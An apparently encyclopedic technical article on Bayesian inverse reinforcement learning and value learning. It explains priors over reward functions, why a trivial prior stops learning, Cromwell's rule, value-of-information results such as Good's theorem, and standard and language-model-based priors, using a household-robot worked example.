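# Priors over reward functions in value learning, and what a trivial prior implies for the learner's uncertainty

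## How learning an objective becomes Bayesian inference

Value learning is any process by which an artificial agent infers which objective it should pursue, instead of receiving a fixed one from its designers as a conventional agent does. Researchers usually represent an objective as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step, with higher numbers being better. In the Bayesian version of value learning, the agent starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The agent revises them as it gathers evidence about what people want, and the revised probabilities are the *posterior*. The prior limits what the agent can learn. In the extreme case, a *trivial prior* puts all the probability on one candidate, and no evidence can change it.

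### Environments, policies and returns

Most work on value learning describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

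A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the *return* of that sequence is its discounted sum of rewards:

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 10 every evening that it cooks, and γ is 0.9. Cooking every evening then has a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. When outcomes are random, the *value* of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Q*(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

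The *environment* consists of the states the agent acts in and the way they change. Usage varies, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the environment as the whole MDP, including the reward function. For value learning, it is better to keep the environment and the reward function separate, because an agent can know one without knowing the other.

### Why designers want to learn the objective

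In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for a good policy. However, a reward function can look sensible and still have a terrible optimum. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. The fault lies in the stated objective rather than the algorithm, and a better optimiser would only exploit it more efficiently. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, makes the same point about a superintelligent machine, which would act as programmed even where the program fits human intentions badly.

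Specifying a reward by hand is tedious even for ordinary tasks. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 for each action that does the opposite. This reward ignores the distance to the cars in front and behind, and the designer would have to weigh each added term against the rest. Recordings of people merging are much easier to get than a correct list of weights.

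*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) introduced *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the problem of determining what reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control. One argument for learning the reward function instead of copying the behaviour is that the reward function transfers better. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, but the reward function still applies, and the learner can compute a new policy from it.

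Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and it always contains the function that assigns zero reward everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that function. Their algorithms therefore needed a further rule for choosing one reward function from the set.

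### Bayes' rule for reward functions

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward function, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over all reward functions rather than choose one. They also showed that when the observed policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

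Write D for the observed behaviour, a list of states and the actions that the person took in them. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R).

Here P(R) is the prior probability of reward function R, and P(R|D) is its posterior probability. The *likelihood*, P(D|R), is how probable the observed behaviour D would be if R were what the person cared about. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate reward function, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

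The rule itself does not supply the likelihood. For that the learner needs a *behaviour model*, an assumed link from what people want to what they do. Perfect optimality is a poor choice, because a single slip by the person would then rule out the true reward function for good. Ramachandran and Amir assumed instead that better actions are likelier but not certain. In the notation that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use for this model, the probability of action a in state s is

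P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Researchers call a person who behaves this way *Boltzmann-rational*, after the distribution of the same shape in physics. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the parameter that most later papers call β. It measures how reliably the person picks good actions. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe the two limits, a β near 0 makes every action equally likely, and a very large β leaves only the best action, or an even split if several tie for best.

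Two further assumptions turn this formula into a likelihood for a whole record of behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise reward rather than experimenting, and that the person's policy stays the same over time. Given the reward function, the observed choices are then independent, so the learner can multiply their probabilities. Both assumptions can fail because real people try things out and change their habits.

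### A robot that may be meant to cook or to wash

For example, a household robot is unsure whether its job is to cook or to wash, so it considers two candidate reward functions. R_c assigns 10 to cooking and 0 to washing, and R_w reverses these values. The robot gives each candidate a prior probability of 1/2 and assumes that its owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2. Each evening the owner does one of the two jobs. The choice doesn't affect later evenings, so the robot can use the rewards in place of Q*.

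On the first evening the owner cooks. If R_c is the true reward function, the probability of this is

exp(0.2 × 10) / (exp(0.2 × 10) + exp(0.2 × 0)) = 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881.

If R_w is true, the probability of cooking is 1 / 8.389 = 0.119, so the robot expects an owner who wants washing done to cook on about one evening in eight. The table shows the calculation through a second evening of cooking.

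| Step | R_c | R_w |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Likelihood of cooking | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.440 | 0.060 |
| Posterior after one evening | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| That posterior × likelihood | 0.776 | 0.014 |
| Posterior after two evenings | 0.982 | 0.018 |

In the last step, the two products sum to 0.790, and 0.776 / 0.790 = 0.982. The posterior from the first evening serves as the prior for the second, which is how a Bayesian learner handles a stream of evidence.

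Each evening of cooking multiplies the odds in favour of R_c by exp(2), about 7.4, and each evening of washing divides them by the same factor, so one of each returns the robot to 1/2. The factor comes entirely from the behaviour model. With β = 0.02, one evening of cooking would move the robot only to 0.550, and with β = 1, to 0.99995. The robot's belief also depends on its prior. A robot that began with 0.1 on R_c would reach 0.451 after one evening of cooking and 0.858 after two. Robots that see the same two dinners and apply Bayes' rule correctly can therefore reach quite different beliefs if their priors or behaviour models differ.

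### From watching a person to helping one

Bayesian IRL began as a way to interpret an expert's demonstrations. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied the idea to the design of very capable agents. Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's, and proposed *value learners* instead. Such an agent considers a pool of possible utility functions, weights each by its probability given everything the agent has done and seen, and acts to maximise the weighted average. (Here, a utility function that scores whole histories plays the role of a reward function.) Designers don't have to write down the right objective, but they must tell the agent what counts as evidence about the unknown utility function, which means specifying a prior and a behaviour model.

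Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan of watching a person, inferring their reward function and then adopting it. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising reward *for the person*. The second flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts alone and efficiently. People who know that a robot is learning from them might do better to teach it, for example by showing it where they keep the spare coffee, even though this isn't part of making a cup quickly.

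Their remedy was *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), now usually called an *assistance game*. In this game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior distribution it is drawn from. In the household example, θ would be either "cook" or "wash", with a prior of 1/2 on each. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise expected return. Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer need not reward teaching or learning separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot can discard the details of its past observations as long as it keeps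 that posterior up to date.

The robot's inference depends on whether it expects to be taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a block-building task in which the human wants one of two shapes. At a certain point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that models the human as a near-perfect builder working alone gives this action probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. If it initially gave the first shape probability 0.2, it raises that only to 0.333 and goes on to build the wrong shape. Assuming an even more rational human does not help. A robot that expects the human to choose informative actions can treat the same block as clear evidence for the first shape, since a human who wanted the second could have shown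 it by placing a block on top.

Assistance games have been hard to solve at realistic sizes. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible values of θ, while its own environment has roughly 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The paper also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

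In 2019, Russell condensed this line of work into three principles, which Bajgar and colleagues restate. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In Bayesian terms, the second principle requires a non-trivial prior, and the third requires a behaviour model.

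### Uncertainty about rewards and uncertainty about the environment

A prior over reward functions differs from a prior over environments, which has a longer history in reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop that suggests products to its customers. The shop knows its objective, profit, but not how customers will respond to each suggestion, so it starts with a prior over those responses (for example, that customers who buy one product of a brand probably like the brand) and updates it with every sale. In IRL, the learner typically knows how the environment works, or can find out, and the reward function is the main unknown.

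Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the reward function can affect a single decision in the same way. If the household robot is certain of R_c but gives the stove only an even chance of working, cooking has an expected value of 5. The expected value is also 5 if the stove certainly works and R_c has probability 1/2. But the two kinds of uncertainty call for different evidence. The robot can find out whether the stove works by turning a knob, but it could cook a whole dinner and learn nothing about what its owner wanted unless the owner reacted, because in most versions of value learning the robot never observes the true reward.

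The two also interact, so a learner that is unsure of both should update them together. Suppose the owner knows whether the stove works and washes one evening. A robot certain that the stove works lowers its probability for R_c from 0.5 to 0.119. A robot certain that the stove is broken lowers it only to 0.362, because cooking would have achieved nothing and an owner with reward function R_c would have been indifferent between the two jobs. A robot that gives the stove an even chance of working lowers its probability for R_c to 0.260 and raises its probability that the stove is broken from 0.5 to 0.58.

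## The base case: what a trivial prior over reward functions implies

The household robot that gives each job probability 1/2 learns a good deal from watching two dinners, but one that starts out certain of its job learns nothing from them. This limiting case is a useful baseline because it shows what uncertainty about the reward adds and when it adds nothing.

"Trivial prior" has no settled definition. Writers on reward learning sometimes call a distribution trivial when it gives one result with certainty, as when an agent always begins in the same state. In that sense, a *trivial prior* over reward functions gives probability 1 to a single reward function. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls such a distribution "degenerate", though there it represents an outsider's knowledge of which reward function an agent will optimise, whereas in value learning it represents the agent's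 own beliefs. A prior can also be trivial about the environment and leave the reward function open. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child knows what career advice each parent would give but has not yet chosen which parent to ask.

A *flat prior* is nearly the opposite, although both names suggest a prior that contributes nothing. It spreads probability evenly over the candidates. For a designer who is "completely agnostic", Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution, under which the reward at each state is equally likely to take any value between −R_max and R_max. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, separates the two kinds of prior clearly. In bits, it is

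H = −Σ P(R) log₂ P(R).

For n candidates, a flat prior has entropy log₂ n, the largest possible value. A trivial prior has entropy 0, the smallest.

### What certainty does to a learner

Suppose the robot gives R_c, the reward function for cooking, probability 1. After any observed behaviour D, Bayes' rule gives

P(R_c|D) = P(D|R_c) × 1 / (P(D|R_c) × 1 + P(D|R_w) × 0) = 1.

The likelihood cancels, so the posterior equals the prior whatever the owner does. Suppose the owner washes for ten evenings in a row. Under R_c, with β = 0.2, this has a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. Under R_w it has a probability of 0.28. The evidence favours R_w by a factor of almost 500 million, and the robot remains certain of R_c. (If the behaviour model allowed no mistakes at all, a single evening of washing would have probability 0 under R_c. Bayes' rule would then give 0/0, and the robot would have no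 posterior.)

A learner with a trivial prior can't become less sure, because its posterior never changes and its entropy stays at 0. Other learners' entropy can fall or rise, since surprising evidence can make them less sure. The robot that began at 1/2 had an entropy of 1 bit, which fell to 0.53 bits after one evening of cooking. An evening of washing would then have returned it to 1 bit.

Such a learner also has no reason to look for evidence about its reward. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by finding something out before it acts. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that this value is zero exactly when the action that is best now stays best under every posterior the information could produce. A trivial prior meets this condition for information about the reward, because it allows only one posterior over reward functions.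 Information about the environment can still be worth having. A robot that is certain of R_c but doesn't know which one of its two stoves works would gain 5 by finding out.

A learner with a trivial prior is a conventional agent that maximises one fixed reward function, whether or not it is the right one. If the owner wants washing done, a robot that cooks every evening still expects a return of 100, even though the return is 0 by the owner's standard. The owner may be able to stop the robot physically, but cannot change its objective by showing or telling it what they want.

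### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians guard against this with *Cromwell's rule*, which is to avoid giving any empirical claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It is named after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule applies to the robot because what its owner wants is an empirical matter.

The reason for the rule is clearest in log odds, the form that Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* uses. The log odds of R_w are ln(P(R_w)/P(R_c)), and Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to them. In the running example, each evening of washing adds 2. If the robot's prior probability for R_w is one in a million, the log odds start at −13.8. Seven evenings of washing raise the probability of R_w to 0.546, and ten raise it to 0.998. But if the prior probability is 0, the log odds start at minus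 infinity, and no number of evenings of washing will raise them.

Conversely, as Arbital notes, a learner that starts with finite log odds cannot reach certainty after finitely many observations of finite strength. A Boltzmann-rational owner never supplies infinitely strong evidence, so watching one will not produce a trivial posterior. But a computer can produce one by rounding. If a program starts at even odds and stores only the probability of R_c in double precision, that probability will round to exactly 1 after 19 evenings of cooking, and the robot will stop learning. Storing log odds avoids this problem.

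For a continuous prior, the rule applies to ranges of reward functions rather than to individual ones. Under Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior, every individual reward function has probability 0, but the learner can still learn because ranges of reward functions have positive probability. The learner can never recover a range to which the prior gave probability 0, or a reward function that the designer omitted from the candidate set.

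### Why an uncertain agent can act like a certain one

An uncertain agent that can learn nothing more behaves exactly like a certain one, so a designer needs to do more than avoid certainty.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the central result for environments with finitely many states. Write R as a list of the rewards at each state, and T^π for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy π. The value of the policy is then

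V^π(R) = R + γT^πR + γ²(T^π)²R + … = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. For a given starting state s, this means that V^π(s,R) = w(s,π)·R. The weights w(s,π) are the discounted numbers of visits that the agent expects to make to each state. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. An average over reward functions therefore passes straight through them:

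E[V^π(s,R)] = E[w(s,π)·R] = w(s,π)·E[R].

E[R] is the *mean reward*, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. So every policy has the same expected value for the uncertain agent as for an agent with a trivial prior on the mean reward. The two agents rank all policies the same way, so no one could tell them apart by watching their behavior.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the identity to infinite state spaces if returns are bounded. Its method trains a neural network with squared error on known pairs of behaviour and reward, so with enough data the network's output approaches the posterior mean. The output doesn't include a measure of uncertainty, but by the identity, a policy that is optimal for it is as good as the observed behaviour allows. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, and the network's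 only input was gestures towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself.

The mean reward need not be one of the candidates. Suppose the household robot can also cook a simple supper and wash only the essentials, which earns 6 under both R_c and R_w. If R_c has probability p = 1/2, the mean reward is 5 for cooking, 5 for washing and 6 for this third option. If the robot can learn nothing more, it chooses the third option, even though R_c and R_w each rank another action first. It acts as it would if it were certain of the mean reward, which it knows is not the true reward function.

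One of the proof's two assumptions is that the agent's beliefs about the environment are independent of its beliefs about the reward. The stove example from the previous section violates this assumption. After the owner washes, the robot gives R_c probability 0.260 and a working stove probability 0.42. Treating these as independent would put the value of cooking at 1.09. The correct value is 0.50, because an owner who wants cooking and washes anyway probably has a broken stove. The identity holds again if the robot includes whether the stove works in the state and averages the reward separately for each case.

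The other condition is that the agent's actions cannot depend on new evidence about the reward. If the owner can answer a question, the robot will cook when R_c is true and wash when R_w is true. The weights w then vary with the true reward function, so the expected return can no longer be computed from the average reward function alone. For an agent that maximises expected return, uncertainty about the reward can change behaviour only in this way. Under risk-averse rules, uncertainty can change behaviour even without new evidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a case in which the best worst-case policy chooses between two actions at random, although for any single reward function some deterministic policy would do at least as well.

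### When the robot should ask

Now suppose the robot can ask the owner which job they want. Asking reduces its reward by 1. The owner answers truthfully, so the robot then does the right job for a reward of 10, and asking first is worth 9 for any p. Without asking, cooking is worth 10p, washing is worth 10(1 − p), and doing half of each is worth 6.

| Probability of R_c | Cook | Wash | Half of each | Ask first | Best action | Best if it cannot ask |
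|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Half of each |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Cook |
| 0.881 | 8.81 | 1.19 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Cook |
| 0.982 | 9.82 | 0.18 | 6 | 9 | Cook | Cook |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 | Cook | Cook |

The robot asks when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, one job is so likely to be right that asking isn't worthwhile. A robot that started with p = 1/2 would still ask after seeing the owner cook once, when p is 0.881, but not after seeing this twice. If it cannot ask, it does half of each job when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise does the job more likely to be right.

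At p = 1, the robot expects asking to lower its reward by 1 and tell it nothing new. If its certainty is mistaken, it cooks and earns 0 by the owner's standard, when a robot that asked would have earned 9. The robot at p = 0.982 is still slightly uncertain, but not enough for asking to be worth that loss, so that evening it also cooks without asking. This is the root of the problem of fully updated deference, the objection that an agent's uncertainty gives it no reason to heed people once it has learned what it can from them.

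These thresholds depend on the stakes as well as the robot's beliefs. If the owner wants the same job every evening and γ is 0.9, asking once gives a return of 100 − 1 = 99, while cooking every evening without asking is worth 100p. A robot with no other source of evidence should then ask whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.99. Asking still reduces the return by 1, but the answer is useful for much longer.

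### Indifference under a symmetric flat prior

A flat prior can leave an agent with no preferences among its actions. Suppose there are n possible jobs, and each candidate reward function gives 10 to one job and 0 to the rest. If the candidates are equally likely, the mean reward of every job is 10/n. By the mean-reward identity, an agent that can learn nothing more is indifferent between the jobs, as it would be with a trivial prior on a constant reward function. An agent that could find out which job was wanted would get a reward of 10, so the value of that information is 10 − 10/n, which is 5 with two jobs and 9.9 with a hundred.

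The mean reward is constant because of symmetry, meaning that swapping the names of any two jobs leaves the set of candidates and their probabilities unchanged. A flat prior alone doesn't guarantee this. In the cook-or-wash example the prior is flat, but doing half of each earns 6 under both candidates, so it isn't interchangeable with the other options.

Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior is also symmetric about 0, so its mean is the all-zero reward function, which Ng and Russell found to be compatible with any behaviour. Information is again very valuable. If an agent must choose one of nine outcomes whose rewards are independent and uniform between −R_max and R_max, it expects 0 without information and 0.8 R_max if it learns all nine rewards first. Ramachandran and Amir also offer an "improper" version with no limit on the rewards, in which P(R) = 1 for every reward function. These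 probabilities don't add up to a finite total, so the prior has no mean reward, and the agent can't compare actions until evidence has given it a proper posterior.

A different objective can break the tie. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that produces several answers at once under equally likely reward functions, each of which favours a different answer. Each extra success raises the agent's score, but by less than the one before. The paper proves that an optimal policy then divides its probability evenly among the favoured answers. Under the plain mean, any other division among them would do equally well.

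### Why information about the reward never has negative value

In every case so far, the value of information before subtracting its cost has been zero or more. I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that this holds generally. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had earlier proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had included a proof in a 1954 book.

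Good's proof covers any set of hypotheses, and here the hypotheses are reward functions. Let R(a) be the reward for action a under R, and let e stand for the possible results of an observation. An agent that acts at once can expect

max_a Σ_e Σ_R P(R) P(e|R) R(a).

The sum over e makes no difference here, because the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1. An agent that observes first can choose a different action for each result, so it can expect

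Σ_e max_a Σ_R P(R) P(e|R) R(a).

The two expressions differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over results. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because the agent that observes first could pick the same action after every result. That agent does strictly better unless a single action is best after every possible result.

Suppose p = 1/2 and the robot can watch the owner for one evening before choosing. Each entry below is the amount one result contributes to one action's expected reward.

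| Action | Owner cooks | Owner washes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 4.404 | 0.596 | 5 |
| Wash | 0.596 | 4.404 | 5 |
| Half of each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Largest entry | 4.404 | 4.404 | 8.808 |

Acting at once is worth 6, the largest sum for any of the three actions. Watching first is worth 8.808, the sum of the largest entry in each column. The value of watching is therefore 2.808, less than the 4 for a truthful answer, because the owner sometimes does the job they want less. A robot at p = 0.99 would gain nothing by watching for one evening, because even if the owner washed, p would fall only to 0.93 and the robot would still cook. The value of information can therefore be zero for a learner that is uncertain and still learning.

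When the agent can learn the true reward function outright, the theorem reduces to an inequality between optimal values. Turner (2022) shows in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the optimal value for a sum of reward functions is at most the sum of their separate optimal values. So the average of the candidates' optimal values is at least the optimal value for the mean reward, and the difference is the value of perfect information. For the robot at p = 1/2, the average is 10 and the optimal value for the mean reward is 6. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of Good's theorem for agents that make a series of decisions.

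All of this depends on assumptions that can fail. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that making the observation must not change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to check that it is. A robot would make the same mistake if it used up the groceries on a trial dinner to see how its owner reacted. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If it expected to misread the answer, or to act perversely on it, it could be better off not asking.

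London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions. The agent's choices must not alter the probabilities of the hypotheses, which rules out cases where asking the owner changes what the owner wants. The prior must also be proper, so the guarantee does not cover Ramachandran and Amir's unlimited flat prior. The benefit can also disappear if other people behave differently once they know that the agent has the information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that judge actions by their worst-case expected value over a set of priors. Free information can harm such an agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it may ignore the information.

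The theorem also fails in *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, even if it doesn't cause them. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave behind a visible $1,000. She offers the player a free look inside the closed box, and her predictions are just as reliable for players who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist expects to take both boxes after looking, whatever is inside. Taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so the theorist declines to look. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, calls the conclusion of Good's argument "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. Savage's framework, in which acts aren't evidence about the state of the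 world, seems a reasonable fit for a robot asking its owner about dinner.

Good's theorem applies to value learning because the unknown reward function is a fact about someone else. An agent unsure of its *own* values is in a different position because reflection may lead it to draw distinctions it had never considered. London and Mohseni prove a parallel theorem for this case. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and at first each sees only a choice between fighting over it and dividing it. On reflection, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives both what they want. The theorem assumes that the agent's present valuation of an option equals its expected valuation after reflection, and that the agent thinks reflection might reveal versions of the option that differ in value.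 Under broad conditions, costless reflection then has strictly positive expected value, because the agent can choose the better version.

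## Choosing the candidates and the prior over them

To avoid a trivial prior, a designer has to decide which reward functions the robot should consider and how to divide the probability among them. For a choice between cooking and washing, this takes two numbers. A realistic environment may have thousands of states, each with its own reward, so designers usually choose a formula that covers a family of reward functions.

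### Standard shapes

If the designer knows of nothing that links one state to another, Ramachandran and Amir suggest drawing the reward at each state independently from a single distribution, by the principle of maximum entropy. They discuss four distributions the designer could choose. A uniform distribution suits someone who knows only the range of possible rewards. Gaussian and Laplacian distributions, which peak at zero, suit the many problems in which most states have negligible rewards. A designer who expects rewards near some other value can centre either distribution there, as Oh and Iyengar (2019) note in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range suits planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

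The table gives the probability that a reward falls at various distances from the mean under each of the four shapes, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution | Within 0.1 | Beyond 1.2 | Beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.8% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 8.0% | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| Laplacian | 13.2% | 18.3% | 1.4% |
| Beta | 4.5% | 35.5% | 0 |

The Laplacian puts the most probability both near the mean and far from it. It therefore favours *sparse* reward functions, in which nearly every state has a reward close to zero and a few have large rewards. For two states, a Gaussian prior centred on zero makes rewards of (10, 0) and (7.07, 7.07) equally likely, because the squares add up to 100 in both. A Laplacian prior with density proportional to exp(−|r|/5) makes the sparse pair, (10, 0), 2.3 times as likely as the other.

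Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior has density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max. It is symmetric, so it implies as many high-reward states as low-reward ones, which doesn't quite fit their description of a planning problem. An asymmetric Beta prior would fit better. For example, replacing the parameters 1/2 and 1/2 with 0.1 and 0.9 gives a mean reward of a tenth of R_max.

A designer can also choose a prior without realising it. Many IRL algorithms return a single reward function and make no explicit use of probabilities. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier IRL algorithms can be framed as Bayesian searches for the most probable reward function, with different priors and different measures of fit to behaviour. Ng and Russell's algorithm, for instance, corresponds to a Laplacian prior, which favours sparse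 rewards.

The width of a prior matters as well as its shape. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) models the reward as a weighted sum of known features and puts a Gaussian prior on the weights. The prior's variance controls how far demonstrations can move the estimate of the weights. As the variance shrinks to zero, the prior becomes trivial.

### Building in knowledge of the task

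Independent rewards are a poor assumption when similar states are worth similar amounts. Ramachandran and Amir tested an alternative on simulated adventure games, in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure, so states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. They used an *Ising prior*, a formula from the physics of magnets:

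P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. If J is negative, neighbours are more likely to have rewards of the same sign. In these games, the Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than uniform and Gaussian priors.

A prior can also encode how closely tasks or experts are related. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) use such priors to learn from several demonstrations together, which may come from one expert doing different tasks or from different experts doing the same task. They also introduce a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrated policy is, which they describe as more natural to specify.

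Sometimes the prior has to cover rewards for actions that the expert never needs to take. Vuorio and colleagues use a game with two doors. One hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. The learner doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger, for a reward of −1. If it imitates the expert's apparently random choice of door, it can expect about −45, ignoring discounting. If it listens first and hears correctly, it gets 9. The expert never listens, so the learner can't infer the reward for listening from the demonstrations, and the designer supplies it as a separate prior.

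The most general option is a *simplicity prior* over programs, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. It covers every reward function that a computer program can calculate and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If R_w needs a program 10 bits longer than R_c does, its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller. In the running example, four evenings of washing would outweigh that difference. No computable reward function has probability zero, but no algorithm can calculate the full prior exactly, and the program lengths depend on the programming language. If what people want takes thousands of bits to describe, the true reward function also starts with an extremely small weight, although short programs that disagree with the evidence will lose most of their advantage. Simplicity also does not reliably separate people's values from their errors.

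### Priors from language models

A language model can also supply prior knowledge, because it can often tell what an instruction is about. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, tested this on a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state. A person who guides the arm around the laptop may want to protect the laptop, may want to keep the mug close to themselves, or may just like curved paths. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" narrows down the possible reasons.

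In their method, the language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each of the nineteen numbers as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its output changes. The quantity to minimise is

L_IRL + λL_mask,

where L_IRL measures the misfit to the demonstrations, L_mask is the penalty and λ sets its strength. Since L_IRL is a negative log-likelihood, minimising the sum is equivalent to finding the most probable reward function under a prior proportional to exp(−λL_mask). However, the method returns a single reward function and no measure of uncertainty, so the language model's knowledge acts like a prior without the learner ever holding a posterior.

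In simulation, a person could want, avoid or ignore each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop, which gives 242 possible preferences. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of these and tested on 30 others. They scored each reward model by how often it picked the better of two trajectories. Their method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use the instruction only as an extra input, and the earlier methods needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. On a real robot arm, the trajectories their method chose fell short of the best available by 44.8% less than the baseline's did. With perfect masks, the reduction was 59.4%.

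A simpler version of the method deletes the numbers marked irrelevant, which violates Cromwell's rule by giving probability zero to every reward function that depends on them. This worked well with perfect masks but badly with GPT-4o's. The penalty version held up, because enough demonstrations can overcome a penalty. GPT-4o marked every relevant number as relevant when the instructions were complete, but missed 9% of them when the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away". Asking GPT-5 to clarify vague instructions first, by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, produced the right clarification 76.4% of the time. This made the masks better overall, but they missed 12% of the relevant numbers.

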